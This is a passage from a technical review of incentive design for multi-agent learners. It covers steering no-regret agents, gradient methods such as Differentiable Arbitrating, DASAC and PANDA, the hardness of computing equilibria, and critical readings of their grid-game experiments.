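| Designed for 1.0 | 13% (7.6) | 100% (5.6) |
| Updates its belief about the rate | 87% (10.5) | 99% (6.1) |

A mediator that overestimates the agents' speed usually misses the goal, while one that underestimates it pays too much. The third strategy largely avoids both problems by inferring the speed from how the agents respond, which it can do because the true learning rule is one of a known set of candidates.

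In a second test, some of ten agents slowed their learning when payments were high, which could prolong the payments. These agents behaved like the others when payments were below a threshold, so small payments could not reveal them. Each agent could be one of three types, which gave 59,049 possible combinations. Huang and colleagues trained an exploration strategy that identified the types almost perfectly after 30 steps, whereas random variation in the payments took more than 300 steps.

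### Steering agents whose learning rule is unknown

A weaker assumption is that the agents have no regret, meaning that each agent's average reward over many rounds is at least about what the best single action in hindsight would have earned. Many learning algorithms have this property, so a designer who relies on it need not know which of them the agents use.

For a designer who cannot make payments, knowing that the agents are no-regret learners is not enough. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study a player who tries to steer a no-regret opponent through its own moves, without knowing the opponent's payoffs. The benchmark is what the steering player could earn by committing to its best fixed strategy. They construct two games that differ only in the opponent's payoffs. Whatever the steering player does, some no-regret opponent can hide which game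 it is in, so the steering player keeps falling short of the benchmark in one of them. Steering becomes possible with more information, for example if the opponent uses a known form of gradient learning with known step sizes.

The designer can also learn agents' utilities from how they respond to payments. If a no-regret agent keeps refusing an action despite a payment of 0.3, the action without the payment must earn the agent at least about 0.3 less, on average, than what it plays instead. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) uses payments and signals to recover the utilities of no-regret agents, which most earlier work on steering took as known. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) extends steering to large populations whose rewards and environment are unknown.

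In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) study games with several moves in which a mediator sees only the outcome of each round. The mediator estimates the players' preferences, computes the best equilibrium it can support with recommendations, and pays the players to follow them. Over T rounds, its shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/4) and the average payment as 1/T^(1/8), so halving the bound on the average payment takes about 256 times as many rounds.

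The mediator announces a context before each round, and even this result assumes that the players keep a separate learning record for each context and have no regret within it. The guarantee does not cover agents who carry habits from one context to another.

Vanishing payments also limit what the mediator can achieve. Since the payments are never negative, removing them raises a player's gain from deviating by at most the average payment that player was receiving. As that average falls to zero, the players' average behaviour must approach an equilibrium of the original game, possibly one in which they use the mediator's recommendations to coordinate. Vanishing payments therefore suit Stag Hunt, where the players can move to a better equilibrium. In matching pennies, the row player chooses each row half the time in every such equilibrium, so a designer who wants 60 per cent use of the first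 row has to change the rewards permanently.

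## How well have the methods worked in experiments?

A gradient method has to do better than trying out incentives and keeping the best. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019) developed an efficient form of this trial and error. The designer sets some incentives, lets simulated agents train until their play settles, and records how well the outcome serves the designer's objective. Bayesian optimisation then fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the incentives with the largest expected improvement over the best result. Mguni and colleagues preferred this to a gradient method because they expected gradients to need many updates, each of which would require solving a new game.

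In the first test, selfish drivers crossed a network of four junctions with a shortcut in the middle. Without tolls, they all took the shortcut and congested it. The search found a toll that spread them evenly. The second network represented part of London, with 8 junctions and 13 roads. After 150 trials, the designer had put tolls on three roads, and the agents' total reward was clearly higher than without tolls. In the third test, 2,000 agents chose where to wait, much like taxi drivers, and each preferred attractive places with few other agents nearby. The goal was for them to spread out in a particular pattern, which they nearly matched within 200 trials. When the target pattern changed over three time steps, the search ran for about 400 trials.

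These tests compared the incentives only with no incentives, so they do not show that Bayesian optimisation beats other ways of choosing them. They also avoid the difficulty of the bonus game because they all use potential games, in which a policy change that raises one agent's reward also raises a function common to all the agents. Agents who improve one at a time therefore keep raising this function and cannot cycle as they do in matching pennies. Running this many trials is practical only if the game is quick to solve. At three hours per solution, as in Wang and colleagues' games, 150 trials would take about 19 days.

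### DASAC, the practical version of Differentiable Arbitrating

DASAC takes its main update from regularised OMWU, one of the two solvers with a convergence guarantee, but uses neural networks instead of tables. One network, the critic, learns from recorded moves how much each pair of actions is worth in a given state. Averaging these values over the opponent's current policy gives a value for each of the player's own actions. A second network tracks these averages gradually, to match the slow value updates in OMWU. The policy network then moves towards the softmax of the values divided by λ, whereas OMWU computes new probabilities for every state directly.

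DASAC drops the trial step, adjusts λ during training, and adds a recurrent layer to the policy network. This layer can carry over information from earlier moves, but the theory covers only policies that depend on the current state alone.

The networks are small. The policy's hidden layers have 32 and 16 units, and if the first feeds directly into the second, the recurrent layer has about 2,300 weights. With two players, the equilibrium Jacobian for this layer alone has about 21 million entries, which fits easily in a graphics card's memory. The time Wang and colleagues report for computing a gradient is therefore a poor guide to larger networks.

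### Two grid games with two adjustable bonuses

The first game, Running with Scissors, extends rock-paper-scissors to a 5×5 grid. Each player starts with at least one rock, one paper and one pair of scissors, and can collect more from nine of the squares. After 25 moves the players compare their collections, and their payoffs depend on the mix of items in each. A player with equal numbers of all three breaks even against any opponent, so once both collections are balanced, neither player has a reason to keep moving. To encourage them to explore more of the grid, the designer places four coins on it, two worth 0.5 each and two with adjustable values.

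In the second game, a predator chases a prey on a 7×7 grid. The prey moves one square at a time and gets a reward of 1 if it returns to its nest. The predator can move one or two squares and gets a reward of 1 if it catches the prey. Without incentives, they tend to end up in a stand-off, diagonally across from each other. Four pools of water serve the same purpose as the coins. Wang and colleagues value the two fixed pools at 0.1 in their text but at 0.5 in their payoff formula, so anyone repeating the test would have to try both.

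The designer's loss in both games is one minus the exploration rate. This rate is the number of squares each player has visited, summed over the players and divided by the number of squares in the grid, so a square that both players visit counts twice.

| Method | Times the game was solved | Hours per solution | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASAC | 5 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 12 | 3 | 36 |
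| Grid search | 100 | 3 | 300 |

Computing the gradient added half an hour to each solution, but DASAC still finished in about half the time Bayesian optimisation took and a seventeenth of the time grid search took. With the new incentives, the players explored more while still pursuing their own goals. The prey, for instance, circled around to reach the water instead of staying in one place.

The setup of the grid search comparison favors DASAC. Wang and colleagues chose to try 100 points, but a smaller grid might have worked as well. The points can also be tested in parallel, so 100 machines could finish the search in three hours, whereas DASAC has to make its updates one after another. It is unclear why the total was 100. The appendix describes a coarse grid from 0 to 0.5 followed by a finer one over a tenth of that range, and with 11 values per bonus, each grid would have 121 points.

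Bayesian optimisation is the stronger competing method. Wang and colleagues chose each trial with the same selection rule as Mguni and colleagues, but searched for the rule's maximum from a random starting point, which can miss the best trial. With only two bonuses, they could have evaluated the rule on a fine grid with very little computation. They also do not say how many random seeds their curves represent, so the difference between 5 and 12 solutions might not appear again if the experiment were repeated.

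### What can two incentives show?

Bayesian optimisation searches the whole range of incentives, while a gradient method follows the slope from its starting point and can end in a poor local minimum. If DASAC needed a second starting point to avoid one, it would take 35 hours, almost the same time as Bayesian optimisation.

Good incentives may also have been easy to find in these games. The finer grid covered values from 0.35 to 0.4 in Running with Scissors and from 0.3 to 0.35 in the predator–prey game, which suggests that the best values of the two bonuses were nearly equal. A designer who guessed this could have set both bonuses to the same value and tried all 11 values of the coarse grid in 33 hours.

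A falling loss is also weak evidence that the gradient was accurate. Any small enough step lowers the loss if its direction is within 90 degrees of steepest descent, and half of all directions are. A random direction from that half achieves, on average, 64 per cent of the steepest rate of descent with two incentives but only 12 per cent with 45, so success with 45 would be better evidence. A more direct check is to change each incentive slightly and compare the change in the loss with the computed gradient. With two incentives, this requires solving the game two more times, which takes six hours.

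The advantage of a gradient should grow with the number of incentives. The table extends Wang and colleagues' timings to larger problems, assuming the game takes no longer to solve.

| Incentives | Grid with ten values each | One gradient from small changes | One gradient through the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 hours | 9 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 3 | 3,000 hours | 12 hours | about 3.5 hours |
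| 5 | 300,000 hours | 18 hours | about 3.5 hours |
| 45 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ hours | 138 hours | about 3.5 hours |

The last column hardly changes because the adjoint form solves one linear system however many incentives there are. There is no comparable formula for Bayesian optimisation, because the number of trials it needs depends on the shape of the loss. But each trial gives only one value of the loss, and with 45 incentives even a linear model of the loss has 46 unknowns. Solving the game once and computing the gradient gives the loss and its 45 derivatives, which are enough to determine all 46.

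Neither paper on zero-sum games tests this prediction. Wang and colleagues use at most two incentives, and Zheng and colleagues use many more but do not compare PANDA with a derivative-free search.

### A random game with 45 incentives

Zheng and colleagues first test the small game with five states and three actions per player. They drew the players' 45 basic rewards at random between 0 and 1 and let the designer add between 0 and 1 to each, so the incentives can be as large as the rewards they modify. The designer's own reward, also random, comes from a separate process with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. Games last at most three moves, so with γ = 0.99 the designer can earn at most 2.97. If both players acted at random, the designer would earn about 1.5.

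Zheng and colleagues compared PANDA with three other sampled methods: Differentiable Arbitrating, the one-step meta-gradient method, and PBRL, the earlier penalty method. They also ran an oracle, which computes all values exactly and follows the exact hypergradient. PANDA earned the designer more than the other three sampled methods and came close to the oracle. The results appear only as curves, on a scale from 1.6 to 2.6.

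The oracle's good result also supports implicit differentiation. The oracle uses second derivatives, as Differentiable Arbitrating does, but without sampling error. So Differentiable Arbitrating probably did worse because its estimates were noisy or the players had not yet reached equilibrium, not because of the hypergradient formula.

Both problems are likely with this test's settings. Every method estimated policy gradients from 16 games at a time. If Differentiable Arbitrating also used 16 games for its second derivatives, its estimate of the equilibrium Jacobian was very noisy. For matching pennies repeated three times, the variance formula given earlier implies a standard error of 54 per cent in an off-diagonal entry estimated from 16 trajectories.

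Every method also ran only ten inner iterations between incentive updates, although Wang and colleagues' method is meant to update incentives only after the players have converged. If the players mix evenly and visit all states equally often, ten plain gradient steps with an entropy weight of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1 close about 2 per cent of the distance to equilibrium.

PANDA did better than Differentiable Arbitrating under the same restrictions. In the bonus game, by contrast, implicit differentiation needed far fewer samples. PANDA also did well with less data than the schedule in its convergence theorem specifies, which at a penalty weight of 4 is 256 games per batch, ignoring constants. The test therefore shows that PANDA can work with small batches, but Differentiable Arbitrating might still do better with larger batches and fewer updates.

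Zheng and colleagues averaged the results over three random seeds. They describe a single environment shared by all the algorithms, so the three runs probably differ only in their sampling within one random game. The methods could rank differently in another game.

### A high score away from equilibrium

Zheng and colleagues repeated the random game with the penalty weight c set to 1, 4 and 10. At c = 1 the designer's reward was relatively high, but the policies were far from equilibrium. Self-interested players would abandon them, so the designer could not count on that reward. At c = 4 and c = 10 the players' combined gain from deviating was close to zero, and the designer's reward was slightly lower at c = 10 than at c = 4. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the penalty weight trades off the accuracy of the equilibrium against the designer's objective.

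Part of this trade-off may come from how the reward was measured. The curves appear to describe the pair of policies that PANDA keeps during training, which the term f/c shifts towards what the designer wants. For large c, this shift improves the designer's score by an amount proportional to 1/c, while the players' gain from deviating is proportional to 1/c². The policies can therefore be almost an equilibrium while the designer's score is still noticeably better than it would be at a true equilibrium.

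The bonus game shows how large this effect can be. At θ = 0, λ = 0.5 and c = 4, the designer's loss is 0.0091 for PANDA's pair of policies and 0.0100 at the true equilibrium. Real players would not deliver this 9 per cent improvement, even though their combined gain from deviating from PANDA's policies is only 0.0001. PBRL gets a similar advantage from its penalty, but Differentiable Arbitrating and the meta-gradient method do not.

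A fairer comparison would use a separate solver to train new players to equilibrium under each method's final incentives, then measure the designer's reward. This would take little computation in a game with five states.

The equilibrium check also leaves room for error in the players' behaviour. All the methods brought the gain from deviating close to zero, but a gain of 0.01 would look like zero on a scale that runs to 0.3. At the entropy weight used in these tests, λ = 0.1, the bound from the section on convergence allows an action's probability to be wrong by up to 22 percentage points when the gain is 0.01.

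### The sentinel and the intruder

Zheng and colleagues' second test is the game between the sentinel and the intruder, in which the winner receives 10 and the loser −10. The sentinel starts in the top-right corner of the 5×5 board, and the target is in the bottom-right corner. The six restricted cells are on the right side, so the sentinel has to defend the target while avoiding cells near its natural route.

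The designer now adjusts the weights of a neural network that computes the incentive from the board and the two players' actions, instead of setting each reward separately. The network has about 1,200 weights for the 5×5 board and about 69,000 for the 20×20 board. Even on the small board, estimating one gradient by changing each weight slightly would require solving the game more than 1,200 times.

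PANDA had the lowest loss on both boards for the same number of sampled games. Zheng and colleagues plot the number of restricted cells visited on the small board on an axis from 2.0 to 2.6, so the sentinel entered about two restricted cells per game even with PANDA's incentives. The axis for the large board runs from 1.2 to 2.8, so the improvement there may have been greater.

The incentives may have been too small to do much more. They can change the sentinel's reward by at most 0.05 per move, or 0.91 over a 20-move game after discounting, while the difference between winning and losing is 20 before discounting. A sentinel that maximizes its total reward will therefore avoid any detour that raises its chance of losing by more than about 5 percentage points. This limit makes the test more realistic in one respect, since a designer can often offer only a little compared with what the players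 already have at stake.

The policy network also seriously limits the players on the small board. It looks for patterns in 3×3 blocks of cells and then averages the results over the whole board, which discards most of the information about where the patterns were. A sentinel can recognise an intruder within two cells, but has little information about the direction of one further away. If Zheng and colleagues used the same kind of network to look for best responses, a small gain from deviating shows only that no player with the same limitation could do much better, and a player who saw the whole board might still gain a great deal.

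The policy network for the 20×20 board keeps the positions but is much larger. The two policies have about 13 million weights in total, almost all in the layer that reads the full board. Their equilibrium Jacobian would have 1.7 × 10¹⁴ entries and take up about 690 terabytes. Zheng and colleagues still report a curve for Differentiable Arbitrating on this board, so their version must use an iterative solver or some approximation. They do not specify which in their list of settings, and the choice could greatly affect how well the method performs.

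The larger board is also a less demanding test than its size suggests, because Zheng and colleagues changed the networks and the size of the state but kept the small board's other basic settings, including the limit of 20 moves. A longer game would have made the gradient estimates noisier.

PANDA came first in all three tests. If the four methods were equally good, this would happen by chance about once in 64 times, so the small number of seeds is less of a concern than the fact that PANDA's inventors also set up the competing methods. They searched for good learning rates in both sentinel games, trying 9 values on the small board and 15 on the large one. But they gave all the methods the same batch size and number of inner iterations, which may not suit them all equally well. Testing their version of Differentiable Arbitrating on Running with Scissors or the predator–prey game would have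 shown whether it performs as well as the original.

Zheng and colleagues measured progress by the number of games or moves sampled, not by computing time. They object to Differentiable Arbitrating mainly because of the computation its second derivatives require. The only timing in either paper relevant to this objection is Wang and colleagues' half hour per gradient. At least for small networks, computing the gradient took far less time than training the players.

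## What changes with more players, or payoffs that do not sum to zero?

In many incentive design problems, the players' interests partly coincide. For example, drivers who avoid a traffic jam all save time without anyone else losing it. A designer can therefore use the players' total reward as an objective, which would be pointless in a zero-sum game because the total is always zero. But games that are not zero-sum can have several equilibria even with an entropy bonus, and no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

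### Two players who both want to match

Change matching pennies so that both players earn 1 when their sides match and lose 1 when they differ. With entropy weight λ, the two slopes are

4q − 2 − λ log(p/(1 − p)) for the row player, and

4p − 2 − λ log(q/(1 − q)) for the column player.

Mixing evenly is still an equilibrium. The equilibrium Jacobian has −4λ in both diagonal entries, as in matching pennies, but its off-diagonal entries are both 4 instead of 4 and −4. The determinant is therefore 16λ² − 16, compared with 16λ² + 16 in matching pennies. At λ = 1 the determinant is zero, so the Jacobian has no inverse and the hypergradient formula fails.

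Even mixing is the only equilibrium above λ = 1, but there are three equilibria below it. Suppose the designer pays each player an extra θ when both choose the first side. The table shows the three equilibria at θ = 0 and λ = 0.5, and what the implicit formula gives at each.

| Both players' use of the first side | Each player's average payoff | Change in use per unit of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.92 | +0.001 |
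| 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | +0.049 |

All three derivatives are correct, but they differ in both sign and size, so the designer's gradient depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

Gradient learners will not stay at the even mix, because if both lean slightly towards one side, each has a reason to lean further. They end up choosing the first side with probability near 0.02 or 0.98, depending on where they start. If the designer restarts training from even mixing before every update, this probability jumps from 0.02 to 0.98 as θ rises past 0, but the formula gives a slope of at most 0.05 on either side of the jump. Wang and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes a smooth loss, so it does not apply here.

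If training instead continues from the previous policies, the players' behaviour depends on past incentives as well as the current one. Players who settled on the second side stay there until θ reaches about 6.6, then switch almost completely to the first. They stay on the first side even if the designer removes the bonus.

The designer can cause the same switch at much lower cost by compensating a player who chooses the first side when the other does not. The equilibrium on the second side disappears once this payment exceeds about 0.64, and after the switch each player collects it in only about 2 per cent of rounds. At the second-side equilibrium, the derivative for this payment is 46 times that for the matching bonus, but the gradient does not indicate that the switch will occur.

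In a zero-sum game any positive λ makes the equilibrium unique, but here the designer would have to raise λ above 1. Without a bonus, the players would then mix evenly and earn nothing on average, so the regularised game would no longer contain the coordination the designer wanted to encourage.

### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, typically because of a fixed-point theorem, but whose solutions may take a very long time to find. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would give fast algorithms for the whole class, and most researchers expect that none exists. Garrido-Merchán notes that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general-sum Markov games because it is already PPAD-hard in single-round general-sum games, which are Markov games with one state.

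In single-round games, a weaker kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium, avoids the problem. A mediator draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and recommends to each player its part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deciding, before seeing its recommendation, to play one fixed action instead. Linear programming finds such a distribution quickly.

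This does not carry over to Markov games if the policies are stationary, meaning they use the same probabilities whenever play returns to a state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Their result holds for two players who take turns, with the discount factor and required accuracy fixed. Since only one player acts in each state of such a game, there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and these equilibria are essentially Nash equilibria.

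That left open whether the problem becomes easier when the players act at the same time and only one of them controls the next state. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that it does not, even with two actions per player. Their proof turns a logic circuit into a game in which each variable of the circuit is a state. One player earns 1 for matching the other's action, and the other's action determines the next state. The rewards that follow are set so that any equilibrium satisfies every gate, so finding one solves the circuit. At fixed accuracy, the result is unconditional if the equilibrium must hold from every state, but it relies on an unproved conjecture if the equilibrium only has to hold on average over starting states.

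Farina and colleagues also explain why an attempt to rewrite the problem as a two-sided contest fails. The rewritten problem has stationary points that are not equilibria, and it lacks the Polyak–Łojasiewicz property, which PANDA's convergence proof relies on.

These results undermine the assumption in Wang and colleagues' theorem that the designer has a solver that provably reaches equilibrium for every θ they try. No fast solver of this kind is known for general Markov games. Adding a small entropy bonus does not help, because the regularised equilibrium is still an approximate equilibrium of the original game, and approximate equilibria are also hard to find.

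The results describe the worst case, and a particular pricing or traffic game may be easy to solve. A designer who changes θ in small steps can also start the solver from the previous equilibrium, which often makes the next one easy to find. This works until that equilibrium disappears, as it does at θ = 6.6 in the matching game. The solver then has to find a new one from a distant starting point.

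Correlated equilibria become easy to compute again if policies can depend on the number of moves played. The solver works backward from the last move, treating each move as a single-round game. Daskalakis and colleagues also give a learning algorithm for players who do not know the game, and the number of samples it needs grows only linearly with the number of players. The drawback is a longer policy. With γ = 0.99 and a permitted error of 0.01, their rule for cutting off the game keeps about 460 moves, each with its own table of probabilities. Nash equilibria remain hard to find this way, because each single-round game may itself be hard to solve.

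### The same formula with N players

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues extend Differentiable Arbitrating to N players with any rewards. Player i's regularised reward becomes

rⁱ(s, a; θ) − λ log πⁱ(aⁱ|s) + (λ/(N − 1)) Σ log πʲ(aʲ|s),

where the sum covers all the other players. Each player's entropy bonus is charged in equal shares to the others, so the bonuses do not change the players' total reward. The list u now stacks N policy gradients instead of two, and the formulas for dφ*/dθ and the hypergradient stay the same. Their derivation never used the zero-sum property. It only needed every slope to be zero at the equilibrium and the Jacobian to have an inverse.

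With three players, payoffs that sum to zero no longer rule out the difficulties of general two-player games. For example, we can add a third player to the matching game who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. The payoffs now sum to zero, but the first two players face the same decisions as before and have the same three equilibria. The same construction turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game, so finding a Nash equilibrium in three-player zero-sum games is no easier than in general two-player games.

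The condition that all slopes are zero remains reliable in general-sum games. In *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026) prove that if play can start in any state, policies that no player can improve by a small change are always a Nash equilibrium. Their result covers a broad class of games that includes ordinary Markov games with any number of players. The formula therefore describes an equilibrium, but the players may reach a different one next time.

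This ambiguity remains even with an efficient solver. In potential games, where a change that benefits one player also raises a common function, Barakat and colleagues prove that policy gradients come within ε of a Nash equilibrium in about 1/ε² updates if the gradients are exact. With sampled play, the method needs about 1/ε⁴ samples if a simulator can start from any state and 1/ε⁵ otherwise. The matching game is a potential game, so its equilibria are easy to find, but it still has three.

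### What does monotonicity require?

Wang and colleagues' answer to this problem is to require that the N-player game be monotone. Let vⁱ(π) be the slopes of player i's value with respect to its own action probabilities when everyone plays π. A game is monotone if, for any two sets of policies π and π̃,

Σᵢ (πⁱ − π̃ⁱ) · (vⁱ(π) − vⁱ(π̃)) ≤ 0.

When the players move from π̃ to π, the change in their incentives must on balance push them back, or at least not push them further. This means that if we multiply each player's change in strategy by the change in their incentive and add the results, the sum must not be positive. If p changes by Δp and q by Δq, the sum in matching pennies is 4ΔpΔq − 4ΔpΔq, which is always zero. In the matching game it is 8ΔpΔq, which violates the condition whenever both players move the same way.

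Entropy adds a term of at most −4λ(Δp² + Δq²). Since 8ΔpΔq is at most 4(Δp² + Δq²), the sum in the matching game is negative for every nonzero change if λ is above 1, the same threshold as before. In a monotone game, any positive λ makes the sum strictly negative. This guarantees a single equilibrium, because if there were two, every slope would be zero at both and the sum would be zero.

Markov games rarely meet the condition, and a one-player example shows why. Suppose a player earns 1 if it turns right in two successive states and nothing otherwise. If it turns right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, its expected reward without discounting is p₁p₂. Both slopes are 0 when it never turns right and 1 when it always does, so the sum for these two policies is 2. The more often the player turns right in the second state, the more it gains from turning right in the first. Most tasks with several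 steps work this way, because a good later action is worth more if earlier actions lead to it. The condition is easier to satisfy when the players cannot influence which states they visit, since the game is then a series of separate single-round games.

Monotonicity is sufficient for a unique equilibrium but not necessary. Two-player zero-sum Markov games usually violate it too, yet their regularised equilibrium is unique, which can be proved one state at a time. That proof does not work for general rewards, because future rewards can give the players a common interest even when their immediate rewards do not. If choosing the same side leads both players to a state where each earns more, they are in effect playing the matching game, whatever their immediate rewards.

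Liu and colleagues' simultaneous method relies on a strong form of monotonicity and applies only to games without states. Wang and colleagues' extension to N players gives a formula but no convergence theorem or experiment.

### Zero-sum networks

The cancellation still holds in one class of games with many players. The players form a network, each plays a separate two-player game with every neighbour, and a player's total reward is the sum of its rewards from those games. All the players' total rewards must add up to zero, although the rewards within each two-player game need not. The matching game with a passive third player is not in this class, because the third player's loss depends on whether the other two match, so it cannot be written as a sum of losses from separate games with each of them.

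*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) proves directly that single-round games of this kind have exactly one regularised equilibrium for every positive λ. The sum in the monotonicity condition is zero for every pair of policies, as in matching pennies, and entropy makes it negative.

Games with several moves also need a restriction on the transitions. At each move, the next state may depend on the action of only one player, chosen at random from those directly connected to everyone else. In a star-shaped network, only the central player can affect the transitions, while in a fully connected network any player can. Each move is then still a zero-sum network game when expected future rewards are included, and working backwards from the last move gives a unique regularised equilibrium for the whole game.

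Ma proves that a version of regularised OMWU reaches an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game in about

N²H³ log A/ε

iterations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of moves and A the largest number of actions that any player has. As with the two-player solvers, the guarantee covers the final policies. The players must know the rewards and transition probabilities and see one another's current policies.

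The proved bound again has large constants. With three players, five moves, two actions and ε = 0.1, its exponential term takes about 100,000 iterations to shrink by a factor of 2.7. Ma tested the method on ten random games of this size with two states each, running it for 200,000 iterations at λ = 0.1 and 20 million at λ = 0.001. The method ended about as close to equilibrium as an existing one that solves each move separately.

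The uniqueness result in Ma's paper provides the condition required to compute a hypergradient, although the paper does not include an incentive designer. The players' interactions cancel in each single-round game, so the equilibrium Jacobian is invertible by the same argument as with two players. A designer could therefore differentiate one move at a time, from last to first. The incentives would have to preserve the network structure, which rules out a bonus that depends on three players' actions at once. Any payment to one player would also have to come from the others.

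The number of moves must also be finite. Ma cites a proof that finding stationary equilibria is PPAD-hard in discounted games of this kind that go on forever. Wang and colleagues' setting, with one policy for all time steps, therefore does not extend to networks, even though the single-round games are well behaved. In a 25-move game like Running with Scissors, players could use a separate policy for each move, but a table would need 25 times as many parameters.

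### Replacing Nash equilibrium with a correlated one

In *Deep Incentive Design*, Thoma and colleagues use correlated equilibria of single-round games instead of Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating even after seeing its own recommendation, which is stricter than the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. Both kinds are defined by conditions that are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so the equilibria of each kind form a convex set. The set of Nash equilibria can instead consist of separate pieces that appear and disappear as θ changes.

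The method predicts that the players will follow the distribution with the highest entropy in a convex set, which is unique because the set is convex. The set includes distributions from which players could gain up to ε = 0.01 by deviating. This allowance ensures that the prediction changes continuously with the payoffs and has a derivative almost everywhere.

The rule always gives a single answer, but the players may do something else. In the matching game at θ = 0, the distribution with the highest entropy gives each of the four joint actions a probability of ¼, so the players earn nothing on average. This distribution stays the same until θ exceeds 0.04, so the designer's gradient is zero over that range. At θ = 1, the rule predicts that each player uses the first side 47 per cent of the time, whereas gradient learners at λ = 0.5 would use it nearly always or almost never. Simple no-regret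 learners approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but not necessarily the one the rule selects.

Thoma and colleagues argue that the choice is cautious because it does not rely on the outcome that is best for the designer. They also note that a central designer can help the players coordinate. But in the matching game, a designer who can send recommendations could more simply tell both players to choose the first side and pay them nothing.

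Computing the exact derivative requires differentiating through a constrained optimisation problem, which is impractical for large games. Thoma and colleagues instead use a neural network trained to predict the equilibrium from the payoff table. A second network outputs incentives and learns from gradients passed back through the first. Once trained, the second network can produce incentives for new games, from 2×2 to 16×16, without further optimisation.

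They tested this on three tasks. In contract design, an employer pays workers according to the outcome without seeing what each worker did. In machine scheduling, taxes discourage players from overloading the same machine, so the busiest one finishes sooner. The third task is to create a game whose equilibrium matches a target distribution. After training, they replaced the predictor with an exact solver to check the incentives.

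| Task and measure | Kind of equilibrium | With the learned predictor | With the exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: employer's average gain | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Scheduling: average reduction in finishing time | Correlated | 0.339 | 0.096 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.211 | 0.050 |
| Target: KL divergence (lower is better) | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
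| | Coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 |

The results were worse with the exact solver in every case. With correlated equilibria, 48 per cent of the contracts left the employer worse off than with no contract, whereas the predictor had estimated 21 per cent. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the second network may have learned to exploit the predictor's errors. Optimising against an approximate model generally carries this risk, because the search favours incentives whose benefits the model overstates. They propose to keep training the predictor on the games that the second network creates.

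The contracts could also be improved considerably. A local search without gradients, using the exact solver and up to 400 trials per game, raised the average gain from 0.05 to 0.29 for correlated equilibria and from 0.20 to 0.52 for coarse correlated equilibria. The network's advantage is speed across many similar games, so a designer with only one game to solve would benefit from adding such a search.

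Computation grows in proportion to the number of joint actions, and a game with six players and 16 actions each has almost 17 million payoff entries per player. Games with several states are also a problem. Treating each deterministic policy as one action would turn Zheng and colleagues' small test game into a 243×243 table, far larger than any the predictor was trained on. A designer could instead apply the maximum-entropy rule to each move, working backwards from the last, but the predictor's errors would then affect the calculations for every earlier move.

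### Followers who do not affect one another

In the model of Wei and colleagues, followers cannot affect one another's states or rewards, and the leader's side payments to each follower depend only on that follower's state and action. The followers are linked only through the leader's objective, which can depend on what all of them do together. Their example is a ride-sharing platform that offers incentives to passengers, who each choose a plan for their own reasons. The model no longer applies if passengers compete for the same cars.

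Independence makes multiple optimal responses much less of a problem. A follower may be indifferent between several policies, and Wei and colleagues assume that it picks the one the leader prefers. In a small example, follower 1 needs a payment of 1 before it is willing to go where the leader wants, and follower 2 needs 2. A leader who doubts that an indifferent follower will cooperate can pay slightly more. A small extra payment would not work in the matching game without entropy, where a player who leaves the second side on its own loses 2.

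The leader can still get stuck at payments that are not the best available. In the same example, it earns 5 if one follower complies and 6 if both do, minus the payments. Paying nobody yields 0, paying only follower 1 yields 4, paying only follower 2 yields 3, and paying both yields 3. All four are stationary points, and Wei and colleagues' algorithm is guaranteed only to approach one of them.

Another test used two robots on a 6×6 grid. The leader wanted the robots to finish at less attractive goals and could pay each of them for doing so. Every run started with payments of 2, but the initial policies differed.

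| Initial policies | Final payments | Leader's final objective |
|---|---|---|
| Best responses to the initial payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| Best for the leader | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| Robot 1 likely to comply, robot 2 unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

Starting from the robots' actual responses to the payments gave by far the worst result. The payments were too small to change the robots' choices much, so the leader had little to gain from raising them slightly.

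With independent followers, however, the leader can search more widely with little computation. Each robot's response depends only on its own payment, so trying ten payment levels for each of the two robots requires solving 20 single-agent problems. The leader can then compare all 100 combinations without solving any more. If the robots affected each other's rewards or movements, each combination would be a separate game to solve.
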